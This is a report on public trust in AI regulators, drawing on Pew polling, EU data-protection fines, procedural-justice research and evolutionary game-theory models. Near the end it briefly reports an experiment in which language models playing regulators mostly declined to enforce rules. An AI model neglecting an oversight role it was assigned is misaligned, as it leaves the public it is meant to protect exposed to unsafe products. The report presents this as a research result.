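# Public trust in AI regulators and how well they enforce

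## What trust, enforcement and reputation mean here

AI regulators are the public bodies that check whether companies and governments follow the rules on building and using artificial intelligence. Most of them are new. The European Union adopted its main AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots) until August 2026. By then, pollsters had asked people around the world whether they trusted governments to regulate AI.

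*Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons why trust matters to regulators: people buy more readily in markets overseen by an agency they trust, companies may obey a respected agency without being forced, and politicians find it harder to interfere with one. Enforcing the law seems an obvious way for an agency to earn that trust.

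Greece and the Netherlands do not fit that expectation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center report on a survey of 25 countries in the first half of 2025, found that 68% of Dutch adults and 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In data protection, the nearest field with an established record, the Greek authority looks tougher. From 2018 to 2023 it issued fines in 2.65% of its cases, compared with 0.03% for the Dutch authority, according to *Data Protection Day* (2025), an analysis of official statistics by noyb, a privacy group that campaigns for stronger enforcement.

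Those fines come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights over data about them, including the right to see what a company holds and to complain to a national data protection authority. Each member state has such an authority, which can investigate breaches and impose fines, and must cooperate with its counterparts on cross-border cases.

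The two sets of figures measure different things. Pew asked about a country, and noyb counted the decisions of one agency in that country. A fine rate also depends on how many complaints people send in, and it leaves out warnings and orders. The terms need definitions before anyone can say whether trust and enforcement have diverged.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a regulator they cannot check. Surveys measure it by self-report. The definition goes back to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which describes trust between people at work as accepting vulnerability to another party in the expectation that it will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues applied the definition to regulators, since citizens can judge neither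 whether companies comply nor whether the agency is doing its work. For example, someone who worries about pesticides but eats supermarket lettuce because an agency inspects the growers is trusting that agency.

Mayer and colleagues use the word trust only when a person recognises a risk and accepts it. Someone who has never thought about pesticides, for example, has what they call confidence, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. It is hard to distinguish trust from confidence in opinion polls. In the median country of Pew's survey, 14% of adults had heard nothing about AI, and a respondent who doesn't know what could go wrong can still answer "some trust".

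Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A manager who punishes everyone who brings bad news is predictable, but no sensible employee trusts that manager with bad news. A company may hand over every document an agency requests because it fears a fine, so compliance by companies is poor evidence that they trust the agency.

A regulator is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on. Mayer and colleagues break trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, which for a public agency mean competence, care for the public interest and honesty. An AI regulator shows ability if its engineers can test a model and find a fault that the company's paperwork left out. It shows benevolence if it puts the people a product may hurt ahead of the firms that lobby it, and integrity if it publishes the cases it lost as well as those it won. A regulator can have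 some of these qualities without the others. A small authority with honest, public-spirited staff but nobody who understands machine learning would have benevolence and integrity and still be a bad body to rely on. Ability also differs by subject, so a government may deserve trust on food but not on AI.

Researchers often measure perceived trustworthiness and call it trust. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues calculated a trust score by asking people to rate, on seven-point scales, whether an agency was competent, took the public interest into account and acted honestly, then averaging the answers. Pew asked a single question about trust to regulate AI "effectively", a word that tilts the question towards competence. A government could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

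*Conditional Values* (2026), a study of public attitudes to AI, warns against treating trust in an AI system's competence, in technology companies and in government regulators as interchangeable. Some people may welcome AI because they think existing institutions are corrupt or biased and expect a machine to be less so. Greeks' low trust in their country as a regulator therefore doesn't show what they think of AI.

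A person can also trust an agency while checking on it, for example by reading its annual report or following its court cases. This is called watchful trust.

### Enforcement and reputation

Enforcement output is what a regulator does and can count, such as inspections, orders, fines and cases. Enforcement outcome is what changes as a result, such as companies complying, harm being prevented, and fines surviving in court and being paid. The two can differ widely. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, €15 million, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. The judges ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul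 the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). A count of outputs would include the €15 million fine, even though the judgment left no fine in force and no finding on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Outputs are much easier to see than outcomes. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues point out that people can seldom observe harm that a regulator prevented, while the media often present a scandal as the regulator's failure. Low output is also ambiguous, because an agency that issues few fines may be idle or may oversee companies that mostly follow the rules.

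Enforcement style is how a regulator treats a company that has broken a rule. Legislation largely settles what an agency may do about a violation, but the agency usually has a good deal of freedom in how it responds. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues divide style into how strictly the agency reads the rules ("formalism"), how hard it punishes ("coerciveness") and how far it hears the company's side ("accommodation"). In one of the invented cases in their experiment, hackers steal patients' health data from a hospital's insecure server. A strict authority allows little flexibility in applying the rules to the hospital. A punitive one issues a high fine immediately, while a milder one sends a formal warning and keeps the fine in reserve. An accommodating one lets the hospital explain itself before deciding. An authority can combine these in any way, for instance by listening patiently and then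 fining heavily. The Greek and Dutch fine rates reflect only how the authorities punish, not how they read the rules or hear companies.

*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across a network of audiences. These audiences may see the same regulator differently. For example, a model maker's lawyers may believe that the AI Office would notice a missing risk assessment, and so advise their client to write one, while most citizens have never heard of the office. Reputation is broader than public trust because it includes the views of companies, politicians and other regulators, some of whom would prefer a weaker agency. A strong reputation can also rest partly on fear, which is not part of trust.

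### Which bodies count as AI regulators

In this report, an AI regulator is any public body that enforces rules against the makers or users of AI, whether or not legislators had AI in mind when they wrote the rules.

The AI Office deals with general-purpose models and can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). National authorities handle most other AI systems. Every member state must appoint two kinds, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. A notifying authority approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems before sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can fine their makers. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the equivalent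 job for the EU's own institutions.

Data protection authorities can act on AI without the AI Act, as Italy's did against OpenAI, because AI companies process personal data. General consumer and competition agencies, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, can act against deceptive practices and monopolies in AI companies as in any other business. The European Commission has also used other laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images made with X's Grok tool appeared there.

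People answering a survey question about trust in "your country" to regulate AI may be thinking of any of these bodies, the prime minister, or nothing in particular.

### Four meanings of "trust tracks enforcement"

The phrase can mean that countries with stronger enforcement have more trusting publics. Testing this takes enforcement records and survey answers from many countries, ideally for the same years. Comparing only Greece and the Netherlands settles very little. Pew's survey covered only nine EU members, which differ in much besides enforcement. In most of the 25 countries surveyed, for instance, Poushter and colleagues found more trust among supporters of the governing party than among others.

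It can also mean that trust within a single country rises when its regulator does more and falls when the regulator does less. Testing this requires asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers with the dates of events such as a record fine or a budget cut. Comparing a country with itself removes the effect of its lasting traits, such as a general habit of trusting or distrusting the state. But one event can affect both trust and enforcement. A food scandal can damage trust and set off a wave of inspections in the same month, making it look as if the inspections had done the damage. One survey in one year, like Pew's in 2025, cannot test this claim.

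Alternatively, the claim may be that people trust the stricter of two agencies more. Surveys that ask the same respondents about several agencies give some evidence, but a food agency and a financial agency differ in subject as well as strictness. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment. They described the same agency to randomly chosen groups, as strict in some versions and flexible in others, and compared the groups' trust.

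The last meaning is that people who learn of enforcement change their minds. The test again assigns people at random, this time to read either about an agency's decision or only about what the agency is for. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues included a control group of the second kind, so their experiment bears on this claim as well as on the choice between strict and lenient agencies. An experiment cannot show how often people come across enforcement in ordinary life. Most citizens never deal with a regulatory agency and know it only through the media. News of a fine might therefore raise trust among those who read it without changing the national figure, because so few people read it.

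### Why older fields stand in for AI

No AI regulator yet has a record long enough to test these claims. The AI Office's enforcement powers date from August 2026. National authorities were slow to appear. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, Marcelin found only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points. Data protection, competition and food safety regulators have years of decisions on record.

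Data protection is the closest match, partly because the same offices often regulate both. The Hellenic DPA, the Greek authority with the 2.65% fine rate, announced that a 2026 law made it Greece's market surveillance authority for prohibited AI practices, transparency duties and a long list of high-risk uses, and that it also handles complaints. According to the law firm De Clercq, a Dutch bill would make the Dutch data protection authority responsible for prohibited practices, transparency and a large part of the high-risk uses. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) examined 14 national arrangements and found that governments relied on existing institutions, with data protection authorities mostly in the market surveillance role, though some states left them out.

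Competition law offers a parallel for the AI Office. The European Commission, which includes the office, has spent decades enforcing competition rules against very large companies, with EU-wide decisions, heavy fines and years of litigation afterwards. Food safety is a likely place to find trust following enforcement, if it does so anywhere, because everybody eats, the harm is easy to grasp, and agencies can count their inspections and recalls. It also has an institutional link to AI, since the law firm Pinsent Masons lists the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority among the regulators that would work with the lead AI supervisors under the Dutch bill.

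The comparison is weaker in other respects. Marcelin contrasts the GDPR, which leaves enforcement to national authorities, with the rules for general-purpose models, which only the Commission enforces. A Dutch or Greek fine rate is therefore a poor guide to how the AI Office will treat a large model maker. A food inspector can also compare a sample with a legal limit for a pesticide, while the AI Office has no equivalent limit when it judges whether a company has dealt adequately with dangers such as a model escaping human control.

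People's opinions of AI also affect how they answer questions about its regulator. In 19 of the countries Pew surveyed, people who felt more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece the gap was 35 percentage points, so a change in how Greeks feel about AI could change the trust figure even if enforcement stayed the same.

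## Theory: why trust might follow enforcement, and why it might not

The argument that trust might follow enforcement comes from an older one about public services. When trains run on time and permits arrive quickly, users are satisfied and come to trust the government behind the service. Van de Walle and Bouckaert, in *Public service performance and trust in government*, call this the micro-performance theory and see it as the unstated basis on which Western governments modernised their services. Applied to an AI regulator, the theory would predict that when the agency finds dangerous products and gets them fixed, fewer people are harmed, the public notices, and trust rises.

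Punishment may have its own effect on trust. Criminologists have found that the public tends to think judges are too lenient, and Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues reasoned that people might feel the same way about regulators. Some may want heavy fines because they expect fines to deter companies, others because they think a company that knowingly endangered people deserves one. An agency that listens to companies before deciding might even seem captured by industry. But people might find an agency more reasonable if it works with companies to solve problems. The six-country experiment was designed to test these expectations.

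### Where the performance account can fail

Van de Walle and Bouckaert argue that good service produces trust only under strict conditions. People must see the agency as part of government, and many don't connect the two. When a British survey asked people which organisations they considered public services, 55% mentioned local councils and only 13% central government. People must also hold the agency responsible for the result. In research by Uslaner that they cite, the state of the economy affected trust in government only among people who thought government could influence the economy. Someone who believes no government can control AI companies would give the regulator no credit if chatbots became safer.

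The weight people give to an agency can also change. Scandals in Belgium made the food safety agencies, which had mattered much less before, central to how people saw government. An AI regulator's influence on trust could be negligible for years and then grow suddenly after one disaster.

The most serious objection is that trust may shape how people judge enforcement, rather than the other way around. People who distrust government may judge every agency harshly because it is part of government. Van de Walle and Bouckaert quote a Belgian politician who met an old man in Antwerp beside a newly renovated square. The city had also renovated the social housing around it, yet the man complained that government never did anything for people like him. Where national pride is strong, a similar bias could protect agencies from blame they deserve.

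Van de Walle and Bouckaert don't think prejudice always determines how people judge government. Customer surveys suggest that people can judge a particular service on the facts, and people express less hostility to government as questions become more concrete. Broad questions bring out negative stereotypes of government, and Pew's question about whether people trust their country to regulate AI is broad.

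It is hard to tell from surveys alone whether trust follows enforcement. De Blok and Van Der Meer write in *What You Get is What You Give?* that proving that satisfaction with government causes trust has been "a serious challenge". Bouckaert and Van de Walle (2007) warn that subjective indicators of government performance can produce mistaken comparisons between countries. People's ratings of their regulator may also partly reflect how much they trust it, so a test needs official records of what regulators did.

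### Fair process and visible failures

The psychologist Tom Tyler has long argued that people judge authorities more by how fairly they act than by what they achieve. In *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, Sunshine and Tyler (2003) used two surveys of New Yorkers about their police to test which of these better predicted legitimacy, the feeling that people ought to defer to an authority and obey it. In the first survey, which 586 voters returned in 2001, the perceived fairness of police procedures had a weight of 0.62 and perceived success against crime 0.20, where 0 means no link after allowing for other factors. In the second, with 1,653 telephone interviews in 2002, fair procedures again had the largest weight, at 0.35. People's estimates of the risk of getting caught, the study's closest measure of strict enforcement, did not predict legitimacy in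 either survey.

Sunshine and Tyler caution that surveys taken at a single time can't prove that fairness produces legitimacy, and that their study measured what people thought of the police, not what officers did. Their findings are also weak evidence about AI regulators, since few citizens will experience an AI regulator's procedures unless they complain about a product.

Other studies of government mostly support Tyler on process. *Outcomes, Process, and Trust of Civil Servants* (2011) covered 33 countries and found a consistently large effect of process on trust, in some models several times the effect of outcomes. *Service Quality, Administrative Process, and Citizens' Evaluation of Local Government* (Van Ryzin, 2015) used two US surveys and found that service quality mattered most to how people rated their community, while process was the main driver of trust. Results also matter. In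 *Public Service Experiences, Trust and Distrust* (de Blok, 2026), fair treatment and satisfaction with the outcome had almost equally strong links with trust (0.15 and 0.14), but only fair treatment had a clear link with distrust (−0.20). An agency that gets good results but treats people unfairly might therefore gain some trust and still provoke distrust.

Even when an agency is fair and effective, its scandals are easier to see than the harm it prevents. *Assessing the relation between satisfaction with public service delivery and trust* (Kampen, Van de Walle and Bouckaert, 2006) also found that a bad experience with a public agency affected trust much more than a good one, and concluded that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues add that media coverage of regulators tends to be negative. If an AI regulator quietly persuades ten companies to fix their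 models but misses an eleventh, most people will hear only about the failure.

### What people can infer from a fine

A fine is evidence that the regulator is acting, but also that at least one company was breaking the law, perhaps for years, while the regulator was responsible for stopping it.

Studies of anti-corruption cases show that news of enforcement can either lower or raise trust. Courts in Argentina and Costa Rica sentenced former presidents for corruption while surveys were under way, and Poertner and Zhang, in *The effects of combating corruption on institutional trust and political engagement*, found that people interviewed afterwards trusted institutions less and were less willing to vote. A survey was also under way in China in September 2006 when the government announced the arrest of a senior official named Chen for taking more than $340,000 in bribes. Trust rose after that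 announcement, according to Democratic Audit's *Anti-corruption accountability measures may actually erode citizens' trust in political institutions* (2015).

Prior knowledge may explain some of the difference. Fang, Lai and Xia (2024), in *Anti-Corruption and Political Trust*, followed the same people through the much larger campaign that China began in 2013. Trust fell on average, particularly in groups that had known less about corruption. That fits the idea that these groups learned from the investigations how common corruption was, while better-informed people had less to learn.

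The effect of enforcement on trust also depends on whom a survey question is about. *Perceiving Bad Apples Versus Rotten Trees* reports that in Colombia, news that the main anti-corruption agency was prosecuting a mayor raised trust in judicial institutions. The effect on confidence in the political system depended on whether people saw the mayor as a lone offender or as typical of politicians. An AI regulator is in a similar position to the Colombian judiciary because it usually punishes companies. A fine could raise trust in the regulator and lower trust in the AI industry, and answers to a question about trust in one's country to regulate AI may reflect both reactions.

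### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a citizen thinks the national AI regulator is equally likely to be strict or lax. A strict regulator announces a big fine in 60% of years and a lax one in 40%, because even a lax agency sometimes gets a case it can't ignore. When there is a fine, one person in five hears of it. These numbers are invented.

Suppose that out of 100 regulators, 50 are strict and 50 are lax, and that 30 of the strict ones and 20 of the lax ones would announce a big fine this year. Someone who hears that their regulator has announced one should think there is a 60% chance (30 in 50) that it is strict.

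The other four-fifths hear nothing and can't tell whether there was no fine or they missed it. Hearing nothing is slightly more likely under a lax regulator (92%) than under a strict one (88%), so a careful reasoner lowers their estimate of the probability that the regulator is strict from 50% to 48.9%. The average across the whole population is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 48.9%, or about 51%.

| Share who hear of a fine | Belief of those who hear | Belief of those who don't | Average in a year with a fine | Average in a year without |
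|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| 20% | 60% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| 100% | 60% | none | 60% | 40% |

If only one person in five hears about a record fine, average confidence in the regulator is just 2.2 points higher in a year with such a fine than in a year with none. If everyone heard, the gap would be 20 points. The 2.2-point figure assumes that people who hear nothing lower their opinion of the regulator slightly, which most people probably don't do. If they stay at 50%, the average after a fine is 52%.

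Making a fine more informative helps less than making it better known. Suppose strict regulators announced big fines in 90% of years and lax ones in 10%, and people initially thought a regulator was equally likely to be strict or lax. After a big fine, those who heard about it would put the chance that the regulator was strict at 90%, but if one person in five heard, the average would be only 54.4%.

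A fine is also evidence about companies, which the example so far leaves out. Suppose the citizen also thinks it equally likely that AI companies mostly obey the law or often break it. A strict regulator issues a fine in 80% of years if companies often break the law and in 40% if they mostly obey it. For a lax regulator, the figures are 60% and 20%. The averages are 60% for the strict regulator and 40% for the lax one, as before, so a citizen who hears of a fine still sees a 60% chance that the regulator is strict. But the chance that companies often break the law rises from 50% to 70%. The citizen has learned more about the industry than about the regulator, and may feel less safe while thinking better of the agency.

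### Models of users, developers and regulators

In the worked example, the regulator doesn't care what citizens think. If it does care, trust and enforcement can affect each other. A research group led by The Anh Han at Teesside University has studied this feedback loop since 2024 using evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviour spreads when people copy whoever is doing better.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, begin with a model of three populations. Users either trust an AI system, which in the model means using it, or don't. Developers either follow the safety rules or ignore them, and regulators either enforce the rules or don't. One member of each population meets the others at random, each receives a payoff, and choices with higher payoffs become more common.

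The payoffs are in arbitrary units. In the main simulations, a user gains 4 from a safe system and a fraction of that from an unsafe one, and the fraction is negative if the system does net harm. A developer gains 4 when someone uses its product, loses 0.5 by making it safe, and loses 1.5 if an enforcing regulator catches it breaking the rules. A regulator receives 4 in funding when someone uses the product, for example through a tax on AI sales. It loses 0.5 by enforcing the rules and another 0.5 if it punishes a developer.

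When users trust regardless of the regulator's record, the regulator's payoff is 4 if it doesn't enforce, 3.5 if it enforces and the developer complies, and 3 if it enforces and the developer doesn't comply. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers then stop complying. Everyone ends up using unsafe AI if it is still better than no AI, and nobody uses AI if it is worse. A larger fine on developers doesn't help, because the size of the fine doesn't affect the regulator's payoff.

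One remedy is for the government to reward regulators that catch violators. Let *x* be the share of users who trust, *y* the share of developers who comply, *c* the cost of enforcing, *v* the cost of punishing and *r* the reward. A regulator's gain from enforcing is then

*x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *v*) − *c*

Once every developer complies, *y* is 1 and the regulator bears the cost of enforcement with nobody to catch. It stops checking, developers start breaking the rules again, and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. Alalawi and colleagues found that this cycle can continue indefinitely. With the values they used for this result (*c* = 0.5 and *r* − *v* = 1.5), and with every user trusting, the regulator gains from enforcing only while more than a third of developers break the rules.

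Conditional trust works differently. Users know the regulator's record and use AI only if the regulator enforces. A regulator that stops enforcing now loses its users and the funding that comes with them, so when developers comply it gets 3.5 for enforcing and 0 for doing nothing. If *b* is the funding, the gain from enforcing becomes

*xb* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *v*) − *c*

The new term, *xb*, remains when every developer complies. The equations then allow a stable state in which all users trust, all developers comply and all regulators enforce. This state requires the funding to exceed the cost of enforcing and the fine to exceed the cost of making AI safe.

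Conditional trust fails to motivate enforcement when enforcing is too expensive. With a cost of 5 against funding of 4, regulators had too little reason to enforce even though users monitored them. Where unsafe AI would still have been slightly useful, conditional users adopted less of it than unconditional users did. Distrust can also sustain itself, because being strict brings in little funding if few people would use AI even under a strict regulator. With a cost of 0.5, funding of 4 and no net reward for catching violators, a regulator gains from enforcing only if more than one user in eight is willing to trust a regulator that enforces.

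All this assumes that users know the regulator's record. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators, who can pay to investigate or can guess. If they investigate regulators, full trust and compliance are stable under the two conditions above and one more. The cost of investigating must be lower than the chance that a guess is wrong, multiplied by the sum of the reputation gained by being right and the reputation lost by being wrong. If the chance of error is 50%, the loss is 1 and investigating costs 5, the gain must exceed 9.

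Commentators can also investigate developers directly. In that version, users rely on the press, and developers keep their products safe to keep their customers. The public is right to trust AI products even though regulators do nothing to enforce the rules.

In the group's latest model, *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as checking less often, and object that earlier models equated it with adopting AI. Some users check a developer every time, and others check only now and then once it has behaved well for several rounds. Users who check drop an unsafe product after one use, so its developer earns from them only once. Penalties are fixed in this model and regulators make no choices. Safe and widely used AI emerges when the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the cost of safety and checking costs little enough for users to keep doing it occasionally. Occasional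 checking resembles watchful trust, which Verhoest, Maggetti and colleagues (2025), in *How trust matters for the performance and legitimacy of regulatory regimes*, link to better regulatory performance.

These results come from models of imagined populations, and several of their assumptions fit real agencies badly. The models have many regulators copying their more successful peers, which suits competing private auditors better than a single public body like the AI Office. The AI Office's budget also doesn't depend on how many people use chatbots. Public agencies may still care about their reputation for the reasons Carpenter gives, and *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) shows how that could replace funding as a motive. In its model, regulators oversee companies more when inaction does more damage to their reputation, and less when oversight is more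 expensive.

Alalawi and colleagues also acknowledge that in their model users can't choose between products and companies can't move to a country with looser rules, and that it leaves out much of the race between AI companies. They call for real-world tests. Balabanova and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles. The regulators mostly chose not to enforce even when commentators were investigating them, which the theory did not predict. However, each game lasted one round, so regulators had no later rounds to consider.

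### Predictions for data from many countries

If good performance produces trust, people should trust regulators more in countries where enforcement achieves more, and trust should be more strongly linked to outcomes than to the number of fines. Trust should also rise after enforcement improves, not before. If people mainly want to see companies punished, the number and size of fines should affect trust regardless of what they achieve.

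If trust comes before enforcement, trust in AI regulation should follow general trust in government, and any link with enforcement should disappear once researchers control for that general trust. People should also have opinions before regulators have done anything. Pew's respondents had such opinions, although some may have been guessing how well their government would perform.

If fair process matters most, people should trust a clean administration that issues few fines more than a corrupt one that issues many. Some evidence from politics generally supports this. *Political Trust as the Evaluation of Process and Performance* (2017) studied 42 European countries and found that economic results had no relationship with political trust after allowing for corruption.

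If the visibility problem holds, trust and enforcement should be almost unrelated in ordinary years, and trust should fall sharply after scandals. If people update their views as in the worked example, trust should rise with enforcement, but only very slightly unless fines are widely known. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could easily miss a two-point shift.

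If trust is conditional on enforcement, countries should fall into two groups, one where regulators enforce and people trust them, and one where neither happens. But in the trusting group companies obey the rules, so regulators have few violations to punish. Fines could then be rarer in high-trust countries even though trust there depends on enforcement, so testing this would take data on inspections and compliance as well as fines. If trust is unconditional, people would use AI whatever the regulator did, as long as they found even unsafe products useful. Trust should then rise with how useful people find AI and be unrelated to enforcement.

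## Surveys: whom people trust to regulate AI, and how insiders see enforcement

The Greek and Dutch trust figures come from an early 2025 survey in which Pew asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". People could answer a lot, some, not too much or none at all, or say they were not sure. Pew counts both "a lot" and "some" as trust.

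Poushter and colleagues surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in the last week of March. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries and met them face to face in 10. The Australian and American respondents belonged to standing panels and mostly answered online.

Across all 25 countries, a median of 55% of respondents trusted their own country to regulate AI and 32% did not. For the EU, 53% trusted it and 34% did not. More respondents distrusted than trusted the United States (48% to 37%) and China (60% to 27%). These medians count every country equally, so they don't give the share of the world's people who trust each regulator.

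| Share who trust each to regulate AI | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 68% | 35% | 25% |
| Poland | 53% | 44% | 37% | 13% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

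Most of this trust is lukewarm. Germany's 70% is made up of 22% who had a lot of trust in their country to regulate AI and 48% who had some. In the median country, only 17% had a lot of trust.

### India's 89%

Trust was highest in India, where 71% of people said they had a lot of trust, compared with 39% in Israel, the next highest. India has no record of AI enforcement that this trust could be based on.

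Many of the Indians who expressed trust had probably never heard of AI before the interview. Only 46% told Pew they had heard or read at least a little about it, while 35% had heard nothing and 19% gave no answer. Since 89% trusted India to regulate AI, at least 43% of Indian adults expressed trust without reporting any prior knowledge of it. Pew's interviewers had described AI to them in one sentence, as something designed to learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, trust expressed on this basis is confidence and not trust. Although 19% gave no answer about having heard of AI, only 6% had no opinion, or would not give one, on whether India could regulate it.

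Pew's other results give little support to the idea that India's score is also partly due to politeness, in that people may be slower to criticise their country in person than by phone. Median trust in one's own country was 57% where Pew interviewed face to face and 55% where it interviewed by phone, and two of the least trusting publics, in Argentina and Brazil, were also interviewed in person.

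### The same regulator seen from different countries

Among the nine EU members surveyed, trust in the EU to regulate AI ranged from 38% in Greece to 71% in Germany. The AI Office's enforcement powers were still more than a year away. People in all nine countries were judging the same regulator, so their opinions should have been fairly similar if trust mainly followed its record.

Greeks and Germans may differ in their trust in the EU partly because they have had different experiences of its regulation, since national authorities enforce much of EU law. Experience can't explain the differences in trust in China, whose regulators do nothing different for Japan than for Nigeria. Yet 7% of Japanese adults and 79% of Nigerians trusted China to regulate AI. Trust in the United States ranged from 21% in France to 79% in Nigeria. Some of the spread may come from what people know, since people in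 different countries hear different news, but most of it probably comes from their opinion of the country they were asked about.

Within countries, people who viewed a power favourably were also more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Poland 61% of those who liked the EU trusted it to do so, compared with 17% of those who did not. In Turkey 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those who didn't, and the figures for China were 55% and 21%. Trust also varied with political leaning. In Germany 43% of people with a favourable view of Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party, trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of everyone else. In Australia 53% of people on the right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 15% of those on the left.

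Past enforcement could still contribute to these links. Someone may like the EU partly because it has fined large technology companies, and may therefore trust it more to regulate AI. Pew didn't ask people why they liked the EU, so its figures can't show whether enforcement affected their answers.

EU members where more people trusted the EU to regulate AI also tended to have more people who trusted their own country to do so. Across the nine members, the correlation between the two percentages was 0.90, out of a maximum of 1. The two percentages were almost identical in Germany, the Netherlands, Hungary and France. A general readiness to trust public authorities would produce this pattern, and so would a belief that the EU and its members regulate together.

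Greece is an exception to the pattern. Greeks trusted the EU (38%), the United States (37%) and even China (34%) more than they trusted Greece (22%), so pessimism about AI or general distrust can't fully explain their low trust in their own country. Something about the Greek state seems to matter, but the question doesn't show whether the cause is the conduct of Greek regulators or wider disappointment with government.

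### Party, mood and country

The gap in trust between supporters of the governing party and other people can be large. In the United States in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Both groups had the same regulators, so the 18-point gap can't reflect differences in what those regulators had done. It also suggests that an election could change the national figure even if the regulators did nothing differently.

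The link between excitement about AI and trust in its regulation extends well beyond Greece. Among Germans, 78% of those more excited than concerned trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 56% of those more concerned than excited. Pew could not test the link in the United States because it asked the two questions there in different months and of different samples. Enthusiasts may expect less harm and so ask less of a regulator, or confidence in regulation may let them feel enthusiastic.

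Mood explains very little of the difference between countries, however. Even Greeks who were mainly excited about AI trusted Greece less (51%) than mainly concerned Dutch people trusted the Netherlands (62%). A short calculation shows how little the Greek figure would change if Greeks felt about AI as the Dutch do. In the Netherlands 16% were mainly excited, 34% mainly concerned and 48% equally both. In Greece, trust in the country was 51%, 16% and 23% in those three groups. Applying the Dutch shares to the Greek trust levels gives

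(0.16 × 51 + 0.34 × 16 + 0.48 × 23) / 0.98 ≈ 25%

Dividing by 0.98 excludes the 2% of Dutch people who gave no answer or don't appear in the rounded shares. Greek trust would rise from 22% to about 25%, so mood accounts for only about three of the 46 points between the two countries. The rest comes from factors that affect excited and worried people alike, which could include the quality of regulation or general trust in the state.

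### Why American trust is 44% in one poll and 31% in another

Ipsos, a polling company, found in its 2025 *AI Monitor* that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford University's *AI Index* repeated the figure in 2026. Pew's figure for the United States in March 2025 was 44%.

Pew asked people about "the United States", while Ipsos asked about the government. An American who disliked the current administration but respected the courts and state authorities might trust the country but not the government. Regulating "effectively" also differs from regulating "responsibly", since a government could have capable regulators and still use them to favour particular companies.

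The answer options matter too. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, while Pew let them choose "some trust", which accounted for 37 of Pew's 44 points. Only 8% of Americans had a lot of trust. Someone with mixed feelings could tell Pew they had some trust but decline to agree with the Ipsos statement. The samples also differed, because Pew recruits its American panel by randomly sampling home addresses, whereas Ipsos draws on online panels. Working out how much each cause contributes to the 13-point gap would require a poll that asked the same people both questions.

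Comparing the Ipsos figure for the United States with the Pew figure for Germany would therefore exaggerate the gap between the two countries. Using different polls to track a trend would be just as misleading, because an apparent fall from 44% to 31% could come entirely from a change in the question.

Other surveys are less direct evidence of trust in regulators. In a 47-country study that KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, published with the University of Melbourne in 2025, 70% of people thought AI needed regulation and 43% thought existing laws were adequate. Someone who thinks the law is too weak may still trust the officials who apply it, and may want them to have more power for that reason.

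### What citizens think of regulators with a record

Trust in Governance and Regulation in Europe (TiGRE), an EU-funded research project involving nine universities and research centres, asked about agencies for data protection, finance and food safety. Unlike AI regulators, these agencies already had track records at the time.

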